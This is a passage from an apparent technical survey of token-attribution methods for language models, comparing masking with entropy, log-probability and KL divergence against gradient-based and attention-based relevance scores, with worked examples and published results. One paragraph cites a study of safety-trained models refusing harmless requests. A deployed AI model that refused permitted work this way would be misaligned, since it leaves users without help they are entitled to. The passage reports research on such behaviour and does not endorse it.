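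Each direction takes K + 1 runs, or 21 for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The test can't show whether the 50 tokens within a group are ranked correctly. Yuan and colleagues also keep the rescaled deletion curve from rising. If hiding a group makes the response more likely, they carry the previous lowest value forward, so a word such as "former" may appear to have no effect.

The VTRACE paper tested eight methods on six sets of visual questions, using Qwen3-VL with eight billion parameters. Its own method, VTRACE, follows the model's internal connections. With image and text tokens ranked together, VTRACE improved the average deletion area by 18.0% and the insertion area by 7.1%. The test is slightly circular because VTRACE also uses padding to balance its image scores against its text scores. Without that step, the deletion area worsened only from 0.187 to 0.200, so most of the lead didn't come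 from the balancing.

ReAGent, which also scores tokens by altering the input, did badly, with deletion areas between 0.315 and 0.348, so the built-in advantage of such methods has limits, at least when the test hides tokens differently. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that its method ranked first on five removal measures. The method partly uses KL divergence under masking, but it ranked sixth of eight for deletion on one of Yuan and colleagues' benchmarks. The tasks differ, so this doesn't refute the first-place result, but it shows that a method can rank first in one test and much lower in another.

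### Testing explanations of uncertainty

Chen and colleagues came closest to testing scores for uncertainty in their 2022 study of "uncertain words", the words that lower a model's confidence in its answer. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to classify film reviews, toxic comments and the political leanings of senators' tweets, then found uncertain words with leave-one-out and with Shapley values estimated from 200 samples per word.

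The test deleted the uncertain words from 1,000 test examples in each dataset, ten from each film review and five from each shorter text. Shapley values and leave-one-out both found words whose removal raised the model's confidence, and Shapley values generally did better. This makes sense because the test deletes several words at once, and leave-one-out ignores their joint effects.

The test is circular because both methods choose words that raise confidence when deleted, and the test deletes those words and measures confidence. Chen and colleagues also compared the results with the original confidence rather than with the effect of deleting random words.

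The researchers also asked people to interpret the explanations. With leave-one-out and BERT on film reviews, people guessed the model's label from the important words 63% of the time and correctly judged whether deleting the uncertain words would raise confidence 87% of the time. The second question may have been easier because the researchers had selected words for which the answer should usually be yes. For the political tweets, people did worse on the second question in three of four comparisons. Overall, 71% wanted to see uncertain words as well as important ones. This preference is evidence that the explanations are useful or plausible, not that they are faithful.

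Chen and colleagues first calibrated the models so that a confidence of 80% would mean being right about 80% of the time. They used temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant. In a task with two labels, this can't change the leave-one-out ranking, because the probability of a label always rises with the gap between the two logits, but it does change the size of the scores. With a full vocabulary, it can also change the ranking by entropy shift, so papers should report the temperature with their entropy scores.

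The study measured confidence in the originally predicted label, not entropy. The two measures can disagree even when there are only two labels. For example, deleting a word might lower the probability of "positive" from 69% to 7%, but entropy would also fall, from 0.89 to 0.37 bits, because the model would be more confident in the opposite label.

### The missing comparison

No published benchmark appears to compare masking with entropy against masking with log-probability or KL divergence. The closest use of the entropy shift is in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which studies why safety training makes models refuse harmless requests. The paper replaces one token's vector at a time with zeros, the vector of the padding symbol, or the average vector of whitespace tokens, then averages the entropy shifts over a dataset and reports a 95% confidence interval. The interval measures the precision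 of the average, not whether the scores are faithful. Positive and negative shifts can also cancel across prompts, as they can across the steps of an answer.

Comparing the three scores directly would take little compute, because the same masked runs provide all of them. Researchers could rank the tokens by each score, hide them with a different removal rule, and track entropy, log-probability and KL divergence in turn. Each score should do best when the test tracks the quantity it is based on, so the six results that pair a score with a different quantity would be more informative. Prompts with planted triggers, like those in the backdoor experiments, would add cases where the right answer is known.

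## Comparison with gradient-based relevance

Unlike masking, gradient methods leave every token in place. They calculate how fast the output would change if a token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model, moved slightly. One backward pass gives this rate for every input token, so gradients take far less computation than masking. Entropy is a smooth output, so it has a gradient too, and adding up that gradient along a path from the original input to the masked one gives exactly the entropy shift.

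### The gradient of entropy

Raising one logit changes every probability, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. If the logit of token v rises by a tiny amount ε, the probability of v rises by p(v)(1 − p(v))ε, and the probability of every other token u falls by p(u)p(v)ε. The effect on entropy, in natural logarithms, follows in three steps:

1. When a probability p changes, its term in the entropy formula, −p log p, changes at the rate −(log p + 1).
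2. Multiplying this rate by the change in each probability and adding up the results gives ∂H/∂z(v) = −p(v)(log p(v) + 1) + p(v) Σ p(u)(log p(u) + 1).
3. The sum over u equals 1 − H, so the ones cancel.

This leaves

∂H/∂z(v) = −p(v)(log p(v) + H)

For the prompt "The capital of France is", with an entropy of 0.43 nats, the formula gives these rates:

| Answer | Probability | Change in entropy per unit of logit |
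|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.90 | −0.290 nats |
| Second city | 0.05 | +0.128 nats |
| Third city | 0.03 | +0.092 nats |
| Fourth city | 0.02 | +0.070 nats |

Raising the logit of Paris lowers the entropy, and raising any other logit increases it. The four rates of change add up to zero because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

To get from the logits back to the input, software applies the chain rule through all the layers:

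gᵢ = Σ (∂H/∂z(v)) × (∂z(v)/∂xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the embedding of input token i, and gᵢ is a vector of the same size. The simplest relevance score is the length of gᵢ. It measures how much the entropy could change if xᵢ moved slightly in the most effective direction, so it has no sign.

With only two possible answers, the derivative of the entropy with respect to the gap d between their logits is −d p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the answer with the higher logit. Every input token's entropy gradient contains this factor, so ranking tokens by the entropy gradient gives the same order as ranking them by the gradient of the gap, unless the gap is zero.

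### Estimating the entropy shift

Replacing a token with a mask symbol moves its embedding from xᵢ to the mask embedding, m. If entropy changed at a constant rate along the way, the entropy shift would be

sᵢ ≈ gᵢ · (m − xᵢ)

This estimate can be positive or negative, unlike the length of the gradient. If the removal rule replaces the embedding with a zero vector, m is zero and the estimate becomes −gᵢ · xᵢ, the negative of the score known as input times gradient. Deletion has no such gradient counterpart, because it moves the later tokens to new positions instead of changing one embedding.

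The estimate fails when the rate changes between the token and the mask. By Taylor's theorem, the error is half the second derivative of entropy at some point on the way. This can be large because replacing a whole token is not a small nudge. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, masking a token leaves them equally likely, and the gap between their logits closes at a constant rate as the embedding moves:

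| Probability of the top answer with the full input | Estimated entropy shift | Actual entropy shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.63 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.30 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 0.999 | 0.07 bits | 0.99 bits |

The estimate is slightly too high for the least confident model and far too low for the most confident one. The cause is saturation, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) defines as a flattening of the model's output around the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the simple example of the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, even though resetting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

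Saturation distorts the size of the scores more than their order. If it shrinks every token's gradient by the same factor, the ranking stays the same. The ranking becomes inaccurate when the output's curvature differs from token to token.

### Integrating over one token's path

The remedy for a changing rate is to measure it at many points and add up the results. Let gᵢ(α) be the gradient when token i has the embedding m + α(xᵢ − m) and all the other tokens keep their real embeddings. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

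(xᵢ − m) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(α) dα = H(full input) − H(token i masked)

The right-hand side is the entropy shift with its sign reversed. Software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of points, so the match is exact apart from numerical error.

In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) applies this calculation to how positive a classifier rates a text, rather than to entropy. Enguehard divides all the scores for a sentence by the same number, which doesn't change their order. Before that division, each word's score equals the leave-one-out score obtained by replacing the word with a mask symbol, so the paper's experiments in effect compare masking with gradient methods.

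The experiments covered three BERT-like models and three sets of English reviews. Enguehard's method had higher comprehensiveness than ordinary integrated gradients, which moves all the tokens together, in seven of the nine combinations. With BERT on one dataset, the scores were 0.392 for Enguehard's method, 0.345 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.092 for input times gradient. The tests also masked words, which probably helped Enguehard's method.

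A word's total score depends only on the two ends of its path, so the sentences in between can't affect it. The method more likely succeeds because every other word is still present at both ends. Enguehard instead attributes the success to keeping the sentences along the path close to the original in meaning.

The calculation also takes a lot of computation. Enguehard used 50 points per word, or 10 in a faster version whose comprehensiveness fell to 0.373. Plain masking needs one forward pass per word and has no integration error. The integral also divides each score among the entries of the embedding, but ranking tokens doesn't require this.

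### Moving every token together

The original integrated gradients method of Sundararajan and colleagues starts from a baseline in which every token has a blank embedding, such as a zero vector, and moves all the embeddings towards their real values at the same time. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the full input and the output for the baseline. This property is called completeness, and leave-one-out scores don't have it.

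The coin prompts show the difference. Assume that the model has no information at the baseline and treats the two words in each prompt alike. The scores below count a fall in entropy as positive:

| Method | Each "heads", repeated answer | Each word, matching coins |
|---|---|---|
| Moving one token | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Moving both tokens together | ½ bit | ½ bit |

Moving the tokens together therefore credits repeated information that leave-one-out misses. These scores equal the Shapley values, but integrated gradients and the Shapley value don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) as the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Along the straight path, x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit, while the Shapley value gives each input half.

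Because all the tokens change together, the scores now depend on how the model responds to blends of the baseline and the actual input. Liu and colleagues examined this in a prompt where the word "Columbia" led a small Llama model to predict "liberal". Near the zero baseline, the gradients were large and almost entirely at the first few positions. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The final scores favored early tokens and obscured "Columbia", which had stood out with a plain gradient. Using 20 points along the path also took about 20 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

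Enguehard found that ordinary integrated gradients improved greatly when the baseline, where the path starts, was the mask symbol instead of padding. Madsen and colleagues use the mask embedding as the baseline for Steerling-8B, the diffusion model trained to fill in masked text. They say the path consists of states the model was trained on. This is true of the two ends, a mask and a real token, but ordinary training on masked text doesn't include blends of the two.

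Sarpong and Commey describe another variant, Expected Gradients, which averages over many baselines drawn from real data. This resembles averaging over replacements for a hidden token, but when applied to entropy, Expected Gradients would average the entropies instead of the predictions. It therefore has the same problem with the coin prompts as the average-entropy payoff.

### Jacobian Scopes

In their 2026 paper *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu and colleagues set out to explain the whole predicted distribution with gradients, not just one token's logit. Let y be the final vector from which the model computes its logits, z = Wy, where W is the output matrix. The Jacobian Jᵢ contains the rates at which each entry of y changes with each entry of token i's embedding. For a chosen direction v, the token's score is the length of vᵀJᵢ. It measures how far a nudge of fixed size could move y in that direction.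 The three Scopes differ only in the direction:

| Method | Direction | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | The target token's row of W | The logit of one token |
| Temperature Scope | The direction of y itself | The length of y, as a measure of confidence |
| Fisher Scope | The direction in which moving y changes the distribution most | The whole distribution |

Each takes one backward run, and none gives a sign.

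#### Temperature Scope and entropy

Temperature Scope is the closest of the three to an entropy score. Write y as its length, β, times its direction, ŷ. The logits are then β times Wŷ, so a longer vector spreads them further apart and makes the model more certain. If Wŷ, the shape of the logits, stays fixed, then

dH/dβ = −β × Var(Wŷ)

where the variance is taken over the predicted distribution. This factor is the same for every input token. Temperature Scope therefore ranks tokens exactly as the length of the entropy gradient would, provided that the shape of the logits stays fixed.

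That condition excludes many of the effects tokens have. For example, "France" raises the logit of "Paris" relative to those of other cities, which changes the shape. Temperature Scope omits this part of the entropy gradient.

The condition can't hold exactly in the models that Liu and colleagues tested. These models compute y by rescaling their final vector to a standard size and then multiplying each entry by a trained constant. The direction of y therefore determines its length, so the length can't change while the direction stays the same. The shape of the logits might still stay almost constant if y turns in a way that barely affects the logits. But Temperature Scope could miss the effect of entropy neurons, which shrink the logits by turning the rescaled vector and may hardly change its length.

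Liu and colleagues recommend Temperature Scope mainly for continuing series of numbers, where the predictions form a bell curve and β determines its width. When a Llama model continued a chaotic series, earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one scored highest. For a random walk, which has no recurring pattern, more recent numbers generally scored higher.

#### Why KL divergence needs curvature

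KL divergence can't provide an ordinary gradient score. The divergence between the original prediction and the prediction after a nudge is zero when there is no nudge, and it can never be negative. The full input is therefore at the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero for every token. The valley's curvature still differs between tokens. For small changes in the logits, δz,

KL ≈ ½ Var(δz)

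with the variance again taken over the predicted distribution. Raising the logit of Paris by 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.029 nats but produces a KL divergence of only 0.00045 nats. Halving the nudge halves the change in entropy and reduces the KL divergence to a quarter.

Fisher Scope uses this curvature. In terms of y, it is the Fisher information matrix:

F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

A small change δy produces a KL divergence of about ½ δyᵀFδy, where F is the Fisher information matrix. F can be computed directly from the output, without further runs. Fisher Scope finds the direction of greatest curvature and measures how strongly each token can move y in that direction. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, this one direction accounted for about 37% of the total curvature on average. Using 256 directions improved the test results only slightly and required 256 times as many backward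 passes.

#### Tests against other gradient methods

Liu and colleagues tested the Scopes on six models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with one to four billion parameters. They used 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a story passage, which people can guess only from the wider context. IWSLT2017 contains translated talks, and the task was to predict the last word of an English translation from German. The researchers replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and recorded the change in the correct word's log-probability as an AOPC score. More negative scores are better:

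| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B, LAMBADA | Llama 3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, IWSLT2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −0.35 | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.71 | −0.69 | −1.34 |
| Input times gradient | −1.72 | −1.12 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.68 | −1.16 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.86 | −1.17 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.77 | −1.17 | −1.20 |

The best Scope significantly outperformed the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients won with Gemma-3 4B on IWSLT2017. The winning margins were mostly small, between 0.03 and 0.16. The comparison also slightly favors the Scopes, because it uses the best of three Scopes but the best of only two older methods, both chosen on the same passages used to compare them.

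Temperature Scope's one loss may have depended on how the test removed tokens. The test replaced them with zero vectors, and integrated gradients also used a zero vector as its baseline. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with padding symbols instead, Temperature Scope scored −0.48 in that setting and the best older method scored −0.43.

Temperature and Fisher Scope did well in a test that tracks one word's probability, even though neither uses that word. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on most. If so, an entropy score from masking might do better in such tests than expected of a score that doesn't target one word's probability. This can't be determined from these results, because the baselines didn't include any masking method.

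Gradient-based relevance is faster to compute than masking-based relevance. For one translation prompt on an ordinary workstation graphics card, the forward run took 0.069 seconds and the backward run 0.027 seconds. The backward run is short partly because it skips the parameter gradients that training would need. Scoring a 50-token prompt by masking would take about 3.5 seconds at the same forward speed, without batching.

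### Predicting the effect of revealing a token

A gradient can also start from the masked input and estimate how far the entropy would fall if a token appeared. Saini, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *TABES*, use this to decide which gap a masked diffusion model should fill next. Their score for position i is

TISᵢ = −gᵢ · (ẽᵢ − m)

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the total entropy at the other masked positions, computed while position i is still masked. Since the token at position i is not yet known, ẽᵢ is the average embedding of all candidate tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities. A single backward pass gives the scores for all masked positions.

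Saini and colleagues prove that the error is at most M/2, where M is the largest curvature between the mask and the average embedding. If one position's score exceeds another's by more than M, the two are ranked correctly. The guarantee applies to the average embedding, not to the actual tokens that might appear.

Averaging the possible tokens can remove the information that a real token would give. Suppose two masked words must both be "heads" or both be "tails", with even odds. Revealing either word would remove 1 bit of uncertainty about the other. But if the model treats the average of "heads" and "tails" as an even chance of each, its prediction for the other word doesn't change, so the predicted fall in entropy is zero. The gradient also misses the dependence between the words, because the entropy gradient is zero when all the options are equally likely.

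The method still worked well. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B solved 73.9% using this method, with answers of up to 128 tokens. It solved 68.3% when it filled in its most confident predictions first and 72.7% with LookUM, a rival method that simulates possible next steps. LookUM did better on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. In a separate timing run on GSM8K, the gradient calculation increased the total time from 1.76 to 1.94 hours. These results show that the score is useful for choosing the order in which to fill positions, but they don't test how accurately it predicts the fall in entropy.

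### Combining curvature with masking

*HETA*, from April 2026, combines gradient and masking measurements. The score for token i is

Mᵢ × (½Sᵢ + ½Iᵢ)

Iᵢ is the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the token, computed from an ordinary masking run. Sᵢ measures curvature, using second derivatives of the target token's log-probability. Mᵢ is an attention-based weight that is zero for tokens with no path to the target position. Like KL divergence, the score has no sign.

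*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* motivates the curvature term with the function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2). At (0, 0), the function's gradient is zero, although raising x₁ to 2.1 changes the output. But the function is flat around (0, 0), so its curvature there is also zero. Only a large enough change to the input can reveal the effect, which is an argument for masking.

The researchers tested each part separately on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. On Soft-NC, one of the tests that Zhao and Shan used with ReAGent, higher scores are better. The full method scored 9.78, curvature alone 2.89 and masking with KL alone 2.23. On a separate measure of error, where lower is better, the full method again did best at 0.108, but KL alone (0.179) did better than curvature alone (0.254).

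In another, more direct experiment, the researchers took 2,000 examples, replaced individual tokens' contributions to the target position with those from a reference run, and measured the fall in the correct answer's log-probability. The rank correlation between a token's score and this fall was 0.78 for the full method and 0.41 for plain gradients. This is evidence that gradients alone miss a good deal, though the experiment didn't test masking alone.

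Some of the paper's other figures don't fit its descriptions. As defined, its measure of whether scores fall on the relevant sentence can't exceed 1, but the method's results are between 4.25 and 5.10. The paper also reports a running time for GPT-J of about 0.46 seconds per 512-token prompt. Masking every token separately would take about five seconds on the same processor, even at its top speed and with perfect reuse of earlier computations, so the reported times can't include a separate masked run for every token.

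### Where gradients and masking disagree

In the shop example, "not" had an entropy shift of zero because removing it swapped the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Suppose a mask symbol has the same effect, and the gap between the logits changes at a constant rate as the mask is applied. Entropy then rises to 1 bit halfway to the mask, where the two answers are equally likely, and falls back to 0.47 bits. The gradient at the full input measures only the initial rate of increase, which gives an estimated shift of 1.25 bits. A shift that large is impossible because the entropy of two answers cannot exceed 1 bit, but the estimate correctly shows that the model was relying on "not".

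The prompt about matching coins gives the opposite result. When a model is almost certain of the answer, the entropy gradient is near zero for both "heads" and "tails", but masking either word raises the entropy by 1 bit. Masking also captures how other tokens compensate for a missing one, which no measurement at the full input can show. Neither method detects the relevance of the repeated "heads", because changing one copy slightly or removing it has little effect on the entropy.

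For long prompts, a researcher with access to the model's weights can use gradients to choose a few dozen candidate tokens and then mask only those. This saves most of the computation but misses any token whose gradient is misleadingly small. Adding some randomly chosen tokens to the candidates would show how often that happens. The gradient alone may be enough for some purposes. In the ambiguous-question experiments of Chen, Liu and colleagues, it did about as well as an entropy mask.

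A large gradient estimate with an entropy shift near zero suggests that the token changed the answer but not the final level of certainty. KL divergence from the same masked run can confirm this. When the estimate is small but the shift is large, this suggests saturation, and the masking result better indicates what the model would do without the token.

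## Comparison with attention-based relevance

Most language models are transformers, which use attention to move information between positions. A researcher can read the attention weights from one ordinary run, so they require even less computation than gradients. The weights show how the model combined its input, but they don't measure how its output would change if part of that input were missing.

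Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. For every position i, a head gives each position j that it can read a weight αᵢⱼ. The weights add up to 1, and the head uses them to average the vectors vⱼ from those positions, called value vectors:

oᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

The simplest relevance scores are the attention weights at the target position. Even a small model with six layers of eight heads has 48 weights for every pair of positions, so researchers usually average over the heads and then either use one layer or average over all layers. These scores are never negative, so they can't distinguish a word that made the model more certain, such as "France", from one that made it less certain, such as "former".

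### Attention rollout

Weights in the last layer refer to positions rather than to the original tokens. By that stage, the vector at "France" may also contain information about "capital" that an earlier layer copied there. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input:

1. In each layer, average the weights over the heads to get a matrix W.
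2. Calculate A = ½W + ½I. The identity matrix I represents the residual connection, which carries each position's own vector past the attention step unchanged.
3. Multiply the matrices from all the layers, R = A_L … A₂A₁.

Each entry of R is the sum of the strengths of all paths from an input token to a final position, where a path's strength is the product of the weights along it.

Suppose a model has two layers. In the first, "France" puts a weight of 0.6 on "capital" and 0.4 on itself, while "is" attends only to itself. In the second, "is" puts 0.8 on "France" and 0.2 on itself. The scores for the prediction at "is" are:

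| Token | Weight in the last layer | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| "capital" | 0 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| "France" | 0.8 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 |
| "is" | 0.2 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 |

Rollout gives "capital" some credit, although "is" never attends to it directly.

Abnar and Zuidema compared these scores with masking. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb was singular or plural, then replaced one token at a time with the unknown-word symbol and recorded the effect on the probability of the correct class. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with the masking scores was 0.29 for the last layer's attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. Attention flow, a variant that treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and finds the largest flow through them, reached 0.70.

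The agreement may be specific to this task, in which one word, the subject, usually determines the answer. Abnar and Zuidema found correlations of only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14 between the three scores and gradients in a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

Both of those models let every position attend to every other. In an autoregressive model, more positions can attend to the early tokens than to the late ones, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases rollout towards the start of the text. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such a model and measured a mean average precision of 23.1 on the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, compared with 73.7 for its own method, which perturbs attention.

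Rollout also does not use the predicted distribution, so it gives the same scores whether a researcher wants to explain the entropy, the probability of "Paris" or the whole distribution. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" only for what the rollout matrices encode, not for how the model's internal vectors change.

### Why a weight is not an effect

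A head can give a token a large weight and still take almost nothing from it. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, split a token's contribution to the output of attention into three factors:

contribution of j = αᵢⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, vⱼ)

The second factor is the length of the value vector relative to the output. The third is 1 if the two point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contributions add up to 1, but some can be negative. Here is an invented example in which every vector is a single number:

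| Token | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.07 | −17.5% |
| "capital" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 17.5% |
| "France" | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 100% |

"The" gets most of the attention and slightly reduces the output, while "capital" cancels that reduction.

In Llama 3.1 8B, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variation in contributions among tokens after the first, but only 8% for the first token. Multiplying the weights by the direction factor raised the 45% to 83%.

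Cunningham and Cirone also ranked tokens by each measure and set the value vectors of the top-ranked ones to zero. In four models with seven or eight billion parameters, removing the tokens ranked highest by contribution did the most damage, and removing those ranked highest by raw attention weight did the least. The test favors their measure somewhat, because it removes the same vectors they use to calculate contributions. A contribution also describes the output of only one layer, and later layers can cancel it.

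### Attention sinks

The large weight on "The" in the example is typical. An attention sink is a token that gets a lot of attention but carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first token often has the highest weight in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models. BERT's sinks include the markers it adds around sentences. A common explanation is that a head's weights must add up to 1, so some tokens must get weight even when none are relevant.

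Averaging attention weights over heads can rank the first token highest for almost any prompt. Researchers often remove that token's weight and rescale the others.

But sinks have a function. Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, and the model's predictions got steadily worse. They found that this vector tends to point away from other tokens' value vectors, and they suggest it cancels the combined effect of many small, irrelevant weights.

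Attention sinks matter for masking too, because blocking attention to the first token could change the entropy by removing the sink, whatever the token means. Replacing the token with another symbol at least leaves something in that position. If the model adds a start marker to every prompt, keeping it visible in all runs is safest.

### Effects without routes

Masking shows that a token affected the output, but not how its information reached the output. If hiding "France" raises the entropy, the final position may have attended to "France" directly, or to another position that carried its information. *Tokengeist* (2026) makes the same distinction for ContextCite, which estimates the effects of removing parts of a text: a high score for a part means that removing it lowers the target's probability, "not that the model attended to it".

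Attention weights can suggest a route by which information moves between two positions. A researcher can test this by blocking attention between those positions in a few layers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and measuring the entropy again. If the entropy stays the same, the model either didn't use that route or had another one available.

The two approaches can also give different results when information is repeated. In the prompt that states twice that a coin landed heads, an attention head may attend equally to both copies, although each has a leave-one-out score of zero. The attention weights would show two possible sources, but not whether the model used either.

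### The 2019 dispute

Before transformers became standard, many text classifiers had a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads words in order. Researchers often presented the attention weights as an explanation of the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this claim on classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

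They first compared attention with leave-one-out scores, which measure how far the output distribution moves when a word is deleted. The average rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.01 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and the predicted class. Attention's correlation with gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49. Leave-one-out scores and gradients agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

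One likely reason is that a recurrent network mixes information between words before the attention layer. When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.50 and 0.79.

They then kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the highest weight was on "waste". Shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. They also searched for alternative weights and found a set that emphasized "was" instead and gave practically the same prediction. Such alternatives existed for many inputs, though less often when the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, probably because a few words decide those cases.

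In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered attention weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for every input, whereas a trained model computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Nobody had shown that a real model would produce the altered weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation isn't false just because another one exists.

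"Attention is not not Explanation" pointed out that some of the tasks used in "Attention is not Explanation" barely needed attention. Giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles. Altering the attention weights on such tasks can't reveal much about attention in general.

For the other tasks, they trained full models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. This worked. On long film reviews, the predictions differed by 0.014 on average, while the attention patterns differed by 0.405 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. They then gave several sets of weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context. The figures are F1 scores:

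| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were usually much more useful than the alternatives, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. But their usefulness to a second network is weaker evidence of what the first network relied on, and tests that retrain the model have the same limitation.

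Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether an explanation has to be faithful or only plausible. They also concluded that their own results should give pause to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention. The difference between the two papers' views of the evidence is therefore smaller than their titles suggest.

Weak correlation alone doesn't prove that attention is unfaithful, since attribution methods often disagree and leave-one-out has limitations too. Jain and Wallace said they didn't regard the other measures as ground truth. Removal tests are more direct. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes how Serrano and Smith removed words until the model's decision changed, and found that multiplying attention by its gradient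 ranked words better than attention alone. According to *Order in the Court* (2021), Bastings and Filippova questioned why researchers worried about the faithfulness of attention when methods designed to measure relevance already existed.

### Learning to predict the effects of masking

Some heads track relevant tokens much better than others, so a plain average wastes information. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give each head its own coefficient, θₕ. The score of a token or passage s is

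score(s) = Σ θₕ × (attention from head h to s)

with the attention averaged over the tokens of the response. To learn the coefficients, they hid random halves of the input by blocking attention and recorded the probability of the original response. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the visible parts correlated as closely as possible with a rescaled version of that probability.

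AT2 was tested on Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. One test removed the five highest-scoring parts of the input, and another compared the predicted and actual effects of removing parts at random. AT2 did about as well as methods that mask the input many times for every new response, and consistently better than average attention or gradients. Both tests measure the kind of effect that AT2 learned to predict, which gives it an advantage over average attention and gradients.

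Scoring a new response took less than half the time of one forward run, while the masking methods needed at least 32 runs for similar accuracy. Training took about 64,000 runs, the same as masking 2,000 responses 32 times each, so training saves computation only for someone with thousands of responses to explain.

Entropy could replace probability as the effect to be predicted, since the masked runs already produce the full distributions. It would fit better in one way, because entropy depends on the whole predicted distribution, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues note is also what attention helps produce. For example, a model that gives "cat" 50% and "dog" 40% probably attends to evidence for both, whichever word it then writes.

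The sign would be harder to predict. Suppose the same head attends to both "France" and "former", and one lowers the entropy while the other raises it. Both words would get the same sign because the head has a single coefficient for all prompts. KL divergence has no sign, so it would avoid this problem, and it would also suit words like "not" in the shop example. With either target, a sum of separate scores couldn't represent redundancy or synergy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights miss interactions between tokens, and they didn't try either target.

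*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) adapts AT2 to models that choose from a list of answers without writing any text. The adapted version learns to predict leave-one-out changes in the probability of the chosen answer. It added 2% to 7% to the usual running time, while leave-one-out was 33 to 36 times slower.

On 3,279 questions, its scores matched human-marked evidence better than the leave-one-out scores it had learned from did. Much of the advantage came from cases that leave-one-out misses, such as duplicated evidence. This comparison tests plausibility, and Cheng and colleagues say they want to find evidence for the right answer rather than whatever influenced the model. A version that predicts entropy shifts would be easy to train on these models because they have only a short list of answers.

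### Attention entropy and predictive entropy

Entropy also appears in work on attention with a different meaning. The entropy of a head's attention weights is

H(α) = −Σ αⱼ log₂ αⱼ

where the sum runs over input positions rather than vocabulary tokens. It measures how widely the head spreads its attention, not how uncertain the model is about its answer. If a head divides its weight equally between the two copies of "heads" in the coin prompt, its attention entropy is 1 bit, although the entropy of the answer is zero. If the prompt doesn't say how the coin landed, a head can put all its weight on "coin", for an attention entropy of zero, while the answer has an entropy of 1 bit.

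Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, use both quantities. They want to know how confident a model is in an answer that follows a long stretch of reasoning, so they trace attention back from the answer to find the reasoning tokens that matter:

1. Set the weight on the start marker to zero, reduce the weights on the ten most recent tokens, and rescale the rest to add up to 1.
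2. Keep the 16 heads with the lowest attention entropy.
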